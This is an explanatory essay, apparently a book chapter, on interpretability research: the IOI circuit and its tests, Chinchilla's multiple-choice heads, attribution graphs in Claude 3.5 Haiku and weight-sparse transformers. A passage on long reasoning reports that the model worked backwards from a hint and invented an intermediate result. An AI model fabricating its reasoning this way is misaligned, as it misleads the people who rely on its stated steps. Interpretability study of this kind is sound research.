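Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, while t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. Lengthening the openings of the sentences barely changed the score difference, which was 3.57, so the position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", not their absolute positions.

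The induction and duplicate token heads appear to supply the position. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads from sentences with altered positions, the score difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads thus have a different role here than in two-layer models, where researchers found that they copy the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads' weights produce the position signal.

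### Backup heads and three tests

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. Whatever the cause, a component can be important even if removing it changes little.

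A circuit could also reproduce the model's behaviour while leaving out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full model. With every other head replaced by its average output, the circuit's 26 heads gave a score difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. If a network had two copies of a mechanism, either of which could do the task alone, a circuit containing one copy would be perfectly faithful. But removing that copy from both would disable the circuit, while the network could still use the other copy. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random subsets or whole groups. But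 when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several groups, so it was hard to tell what was missing from the circuit.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters. A head passes if removing some set of other heads makes its contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, but for two of the backup name movers the contribution was only 0.04, about 1% of the original score difference.

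A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its score difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so by faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. But it did worse than the 26-head circuit when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, and about as badly under the greedy search. Evidently, leaving out parts with opposite effects can improve a circuit's faithfulness score.

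### How much the 87% depends on the method

The score depends on what researchers substitute for the missing heads' outputs. Setting the outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on their usual average. Ordinary IOI sentences always repeat one name, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names, and they computed a separate average for each template to keep the grammar.

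The circuit therefore gets a good deal of help from the averages, which can still indicate that the next token should be a name, and from the MLPs, which all stay in place. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model prefer the wrong name, with a score difference of −1.1. The 87% measures how well 26 heads choose between two names when the MLPs are intact and the averages supply the sentence structure, not how much of the whole computation the researchers have explained.

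Wang and colleagues also tested the model on altered sentences. If it relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the second mention of the giver. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. When the extra sentence was about John, the giver, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

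This supports the account but also shows that it is incomplete. If GPT-2 small only discarded repeated names, it would have no names left to choose between here, yet it still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in more than three quarters of cases. In these sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the recipient, which the original sentences could not reveal. Wang and colleagues concede that they do not fully understand what happens, and that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

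### Automated searches and provable circuits

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy, who helped find it, and other colleagues then developed Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the method mentioned earlier that removes components one at a time. A small example shows how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

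The two ReLU terms cancel, so the last term alone is a perfect circuit. But removing any single term changes the output, so a search that removes one term at a time will keep all three. The order in which the search visits components also affects the result.

The example comes from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which proves when such a search can be trusted. The key condition is that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If this holds, removing components one at a time leads to a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. A different set of components might still form a smaller faithful circuit. The IOI results do not meet the condition. If "faithful" means a score difference within 0.2 of the model's, the 13-head circuit is faithful, but the 26-head circuit that contains it is not.

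The researchers also replaced spot checks with proofs. They joined a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network and used verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region around some test images. They could prove the same when the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs in such a region can produce. They then checked whether circuits found by ordinary patching met this last standard:

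| Network's task | Components | Robust, zero patching | Robust, mean patching | Average time to find a provably robust circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 57% | 63% | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 58% | 56% | 12 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 38% | 41% | 48 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 filters | 46% | 33% | 90 minutes |

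Ordinary patching took less than a second and found circuits of about the same size, but many failed when the replacement values changed slightly. Neither zero nor mean patching was consistently better. Uncertainty about replacement values is therefore not limited to GPT-2.

These proofs are far from covering the IOI circuit. The digit-reading network has 10,479 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-2 small's 117 million, and none of the four networks processes language. Each circuit's guarantee also covers only inputs close to a few images, usually three. For text, researchers would have to define closeness differently, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

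Some researchers now use language models to automate interpretability. The IOI circuit is an obvious test because its answer is already known, but an automated system that arrives at the published circuit may be repeating what was in the language model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups and credits the work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-5 also wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the giver's score directly, whereas they mainly act by changing where the name movers attend.

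### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these methods work on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. The researchers studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D, using six topics from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions. They tried to explain only how Chinchilla matches the right answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right.

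Smaller models in the same family can't do this. A version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance. It scored 32% when judged on the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65% on the same two tests. Even when a question only asked which option matched a given token, the smaller models did no better than chance, so nobody could have studied this behaviour in them. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models probably fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard.

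In the first part of the analysis, the researchers could calculate the direct effects of all 5,200 components together, without testing each one separately, because every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 MLPs produced 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter. When the researchers replaced the activations of these 45 components with their activations on a different question, Chinchilla mostly switched to that question's answer.

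The heads fell into four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters, and "single letter" heads mostly attend to the same letter whatever the answer is. "Amplification" heads probably strengthen information already present at the last few positions. Most of the MLPs favour one or two letters. So some of Chinchilla's ability may come from parts that do not follow the general rule of finding the right answer and reading off its letter.

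The correct letter heads attend to the answer letters themselves rather than to the text of the answers. Each letter comes before its answer, and attention heads can only attend to the current and earlier tokens, so the position of "B" contains no information about the text of answer B. Information about the right answer must therefore reach the correct letter heads by another route. Lieberum and colleagues found other heads, called content gatherers, that attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer. The correct letter heads use this information to select a letter. The most prominent content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, affects the output mainly through the correct letter heads.

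This account covers the end of the circuit better than the beginning, and Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every connection. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects in the patching tests. Later parts of the model may reduce scores that are too high, or they may compensate for the patch, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

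### Three dimensions and four letters

Lieberum and colleagues also investigated what information determines where the correct letter heads attend. The heads' queries and keys are vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers collected them for 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and found the directions in which the vectors varied most. Three directions accounted for about 65% to 80% of the variation, and the heads performed just as well when the researchers kept only those three. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query pointed roughly towards the cluster for the right letter.

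The choice of questions explains part of this large simplification. Four points span at most three dimensions after subtracting their average, so a head that only has to tell four letters apart needs at most three, however complicated its behaviour is elsewhere.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same compressed heads should work with other labels:

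| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both a general feature for an item's place in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have rarely seen lists labelled with random letters, so its feature for list position works less well for them.

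The researchers also tried to write the heads' behaviour as a short program, with variables such as "correct item number". These names were right only "to a first approximation", and would not help anyone predict what the heads do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. In terms of Olah's comparison with computer programs, the researchers located the variables and could use them to change the output, but could not name them accurately.

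### Whether circuits spread out in larger models

Researchers could therefore find the important components at 70 billion parameters but only partly interpret them. It is less clear whether circuits become more complicated as models grow. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and again found that few heads directly affect the output. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complex mechanism than in GPT-2 small.

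In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compares six models on three tasks and argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. Three are Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. The other three are Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of six or seven heads share keys and values. Sharing them saves memory when the model runs, and Venkatesh says most leading commercial models use this design or something similar.

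Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The fewer removals this takes, the more concentrated the circuit.

| Model | IOI | Repeated random tokens | Facts known to all three models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
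| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper's text gives eight removals, not one, for facts in the smallest Qwen model. The smallest Pythia model could not do the repeated-token task at all, so its result there means little.)

The figures suggest that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how many removals a model needs. Neither family needs steadily more removals on all three tasks as its models grow, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs fewer than the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. This is evidence that larger models do not always have more diffuse circuits, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

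The claim about attention design is much weaker. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for the factual questions. The comparison has only two cases, because the three sizes from each family are not independent tests of the design. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating architecture from training would require models that differ only in their attention layers.

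The removal counts may also not be comparable, because one removal may disable more heads in some models than in others. For the factual questions, the most important heads in the three Qwen models are numbers 7, 6 and 0 in their layers, counting from zero. Each is the first head in its group. This would happen by chance only about once in 300 times, but it would be expected if each removal disabled a whole group and the results listed the group under its lowest head number. If so, six removals in the largest Qwen model could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that the largest Pythia model needed for repeated tokens. The difference on IOI, between one removal and two to five, could also disappear, but the difference on factual questions would remain.

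Another problem with the IOI scores is that the Pythia models assigned the recipient only 1.3 to 1.7 times the probability of the giver, compared with about 35 times for GPT-2 small on its own set of sentences. Even a small disturbance can remove 80% of such a slight preference.

Even a true bottleneck might not be a concentrated circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer, and everything later in the model can depend on what that layer does. Removing the first MLP from GPT-2 small also reverses its preference between the names, but Wang and colleagues did not conclude that this MLP identifies indirect objects. For comparison, Venkatesh removed heads in other layers, which did no damage. This shows that the first-layer head is necessary, but not that its role is specific to the task. A better control would measure how much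 removing it harms the prediction of ordinary text.

It would help if different models shared the same circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call this a fundamental premise of the field and write that without it, understanding language models would be "practically doomed to failure". That goes too far, since researchers could still study the particular models that people use. But this would take much more work, and the differences between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium suggest that some of the extra work is unavoidable.

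### What the same heads do on other inputs

Studying a narrow set of inputs makes it possible to find a circuit, but researchers still don't know what the circuit does on all other inputs. A modest change of inputs can affect the result more than a change of model. In the largest Pythia model, Venkatesh had to remove 93 heads to disrupt recall of the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 to disrupt recall of the 357 facts that this model knew.

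Wang and colleagues also briefly tested GPT-2 small outside their templates, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads in the model, and the two main induction heads also behaved as expected. Most of the name movers affected predictions on these sequences too, even though the sequences contained no sentences about giving, so moving names is probably one instance of a more general function. One of the duplicate token heads did not respond to repeated random tokens. On ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it also attended to the earlier mention.

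Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla uses largely the same components to answer their artificial multiple-choice questions as it does to answer MMLU questions. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of questions they tested and offer no evidence about what these components do in ordinary text.

Restricting the inputs can also make a network look more redundant than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce several parts that do exactly the same thing. Two heads that function differently across the full training text could still look interchangeable on sentences about Mary and John. Some of the eight backup name movers may be heads like this, used mainly on text that nobody examined.

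Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers to stop it from naming recipients would reduce its preference for the right name by only 5%. It would also change the model's behaviour on other text, in ways that can't be predicted from the study of the circuit.

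## Single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers who found the IOI circuit wanted it to hold for every sentence their templates could produce. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers with the narrower aim of explaining why a model produced one token after one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, released in October 2024. Olah had listed explaining a network near a single input as one possible response to the curse of dimensionality. This approach lets researchers study a commercial model on almost any short prompt, but they have to start again for each new prompt.

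### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model without explaining how the model computed them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using a few features from a large dictionary, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

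a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from this layer's features and those of every earlier layer:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

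Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. If the model does this, the shorter explanation leaves out part of the mechanism.

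The researchers replace all of a model's MLPs with a transcoder and call the result the replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because later transcoder layers receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted.

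### From the replacement model to a graph

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers record the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted output on that prompt, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns, and the divisors used in normalisation, at their values in the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

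With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st.

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature and w_st is the weight of its connection to the target. If a "Dallas" feature had a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2 to the "Texas" feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. But the weight includes the attention shares on this prompt. On another prompt, the relevant heads might attend elsewhere, leaving the same two features unconnected. The error terms and the set of active features also change between prompts, so the explanation applies only to this prompt.

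The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the connections into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, then multiply along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplied half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplied 40% of the input to the output "Austin", that path would give "Dallas" an influence of 20%. With M as the matrix of rescaled connections, the sum over all paths is

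M + M² + M³ + ….

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the graph nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. They show how different cutoffs change the graph for a prompt ending in an unfinished acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

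| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, a researcher labels the features and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes". In one acronym prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. The simple diagrams in the two papers therefore depend on many individual judgements.

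### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then the capital. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin".

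The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

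The researchers then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a set of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although the researchers sometimes had to activate features more strongly for places that are not US states.

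The change in the model's answer is better evidence than the changes in other features. During an intervention, the researchers hold MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, a direct effect in the graph is certain to appear in the experiment, because both are calculated with the same multiplication. The weakening of "Texas" may therefore be partly automatic. Nothing forces the model to output "Sacramento", and Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important test.

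The swap is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on this route to produce "Austin", because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention and left the shortcut in place.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is their own judgement about prompts they selected, so it isn't an estimate for all the prompts people send to Claude. The published cases come from the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

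When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Checking that understanding by intervention can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

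Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with the original models more systematically. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were slightly less faithful on this test. A graph's predictions about distant, indirect effects are therefore less trustworthy than those about nearby ones.

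The researchers who developed the method ran all these tests. Explanations that rely on a substitute model generally face this difficulty, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

The transcoder's errors are another reason for failure. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled letters and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the refusal features were active. The transcoder had presumably been trained on little text like this. Safety auditors would often want to examine such unusual inputs. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their current methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence of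 its safety.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Holding attention fixed lets researchers follow information from one token to another, but the resulting graph doesn't explain why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows the obvious link between the earlier "Sally" and the output, but omits the matching step that makes an induction head work. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in a two-layer model four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as a step backwards. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When the model correctly answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter from option B but not why it chose that option.

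Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head scores a pair of positions by combining their residual streams, q and k, through a matrix: score = qᵀW_QK k. If each stream is a sum of features with directions dᵢ and strengths qᵢ and kⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢkⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

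Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature where those heads use it for matching. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

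An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as the name that followed "Aunt". In the two-layer model, a head did this by attending to the preceding token, whatever it was. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention seemed to depend mainly on a first name following a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr". But Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may also use the two-layer model's more general mechanism.

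For the multiple-choice question, the relevant attention heads attended to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers could not determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

The researchers were also surprised by how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. They had expected it to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without first calculating the sum.

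The extension also has limitations. Two features in distant layers can affect each other through sequences of attention heads, and the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. But the connections then pass through the real MLPs, which are not linear, and this may make the explanation even more specific to the prompt. The method also explains the score of each position separately, although positions compete for attention, so researchers still have to look by hand for the reasons a head did not attend to something else.

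### Explaining one prompt and explaining a model

Lindsey and colleagues call their findings "existence proofs" because they show that a mechanism operates on at least one prompt. The Oakland graph had the same structure as the Dallas graph, which suggests that the mechanism extends to other cities, but two graphs aren't enough to establish how widely it applies. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms are common but say they cannot guarantee it.

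Comparing graphs is difficult because similar prompts may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general feature for saying this word would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. This feature splitting seemed to increase with dictionary size, so a more detailed transcoder can make general mechanisms harder to see.

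A graph also shows only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, such as recognition of a famous name. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, these features are inactive, so the graph omits them, even though their suppression is part of why the model answers. Researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

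One way to go beyond single prompts is to study the connections between transcoder features that don't depend on the prompt. Millions of features share the residual stream, so a feature has nonzero connections even to features that are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To reduce it, they multiplied each connection V_ij from feature i to feature j by a measure of how strongly the two are active together:

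V_ij × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is an average over many tokens. This removed many connections that made no sense. But when one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the correction also hides that relationship.

They had more success when they restricted the inputs to the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the approximate size of the answer while others work out the last digit. A feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input before the threshold is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, so

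input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model avoids this problem by using intermediate features. For example, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

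Because there were only 10,000 inputs, the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all of them, and they found that they had mislabelled several. For example, based on examples in ordinary text, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be even less accurate for features such as those involved in refusals, where nobody can list all the relevant inputs.

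Other groups can now make graphs for their own models. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It builds graphs for models that already have trained transcoders and lets users intervene on the features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

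Reading the graphs is still slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* attempts to automate this, partly because thousands of nodes remain even for short prompts. Existing automated methods label each feature from examples of text that activate it, often without checking the label. Checking matters because, as the mistakes with addition show, a label can fit the examples and still give the wrong account of a computation.

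### Answers that unfold over many tokens

Each attribution graph explains one output token. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A graph for the last token of a long answer therefore doesn't explain why the model wrote the earlier ones. A researcher has to make another graph to explain any of those.

One graph can sometimes show a process that spans several words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a line ending in "habit", and adding a "green" feature produced one ending in "green". Intervening the same way at other positions did not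 change the last word. This is good evidence that the model selected a rhyme before it began the line. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked them or because the model doesn't always plan.

The poem was short, and the researchers knew which word to start from. Long chains of reasoning are harder to analyse. In one case, the researchers gave the model a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer, and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate result. To discover this, they had to examine the token where the model wrote that result. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, researchers may not know in advance which ones matter. At one or two hours per graph, reading a graph for every token would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, even if longer prompts took no more time than short ones.

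Longer prompts also produce much larger graphs. With 235 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has about 11,750 active features and up to 69 million pairs. A 5,000-token prompt would have 100 times as many active features and 10,000 times as many pairs. Ameisen and colleagues can limit the computation by following only the most influential nodes, but researchers still have to work out what those nodes do.

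Other researchers trace influence between pieces of text rather than between the model's internal features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph, whose nodes are the prompt and the pieces of text that the model generates. The influences on each generated piece add up to 100%. Suppose an answer depends 80% on an earlier reasoning step and 20% on sentence B of the prompt, while that step depends 90% on sentence A and 10% on B. Multiplying the percentages along each path and adding the results for each sentence assigns 72% of the answer to A and 28% to B.

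This avoids a problem described in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, where older methods tend to attribute an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. Those methods also become extremely slow on long answers, and the paper proposes a faster one called FlashTrace. Such tools could help a researcher decide which tokens to study with a graph of internal features. In the Dallas example, they could identify "Dallas" as important but could not detect the intermediate "Texas" features, because the model never wrote "Texas".

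## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

Researchers use attribution graphs to explain networks that weren't trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the idea as giving a network many more neurons but giving each one only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The researchers wanted to find circuits that apply to every input of a given kind, not just one prompt, and to trace them down to single neurons and weights.

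The resulting models appear to have much smaller circuits, but they take a lot of compute to train. A later replication also found that the procedure for extracting circuits can return circuits that the model doesn't use.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They read up to 256 tokens of Python code at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models generated the training data, which includes 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code.

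After each training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero. If they were keeping half of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the fraction kept falls, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the training algorithm still computes an update for it at every step.

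With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many channels, as models do in superposition. Researchers can widen the model without adding nonzero weights, which leaves more room for concepts to have their own neurons. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, so that about one in four is nonzero at each point where a layer reads or writes. They gave the model a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, like the table that describes a transformer with no layers, so that the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

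### Pruning a model down to one task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable holds a set, or `+=` if it holds a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still does the task well.

The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads in the IOI circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

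To choose the nodes, Gao and colleagues learn a number for each one. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

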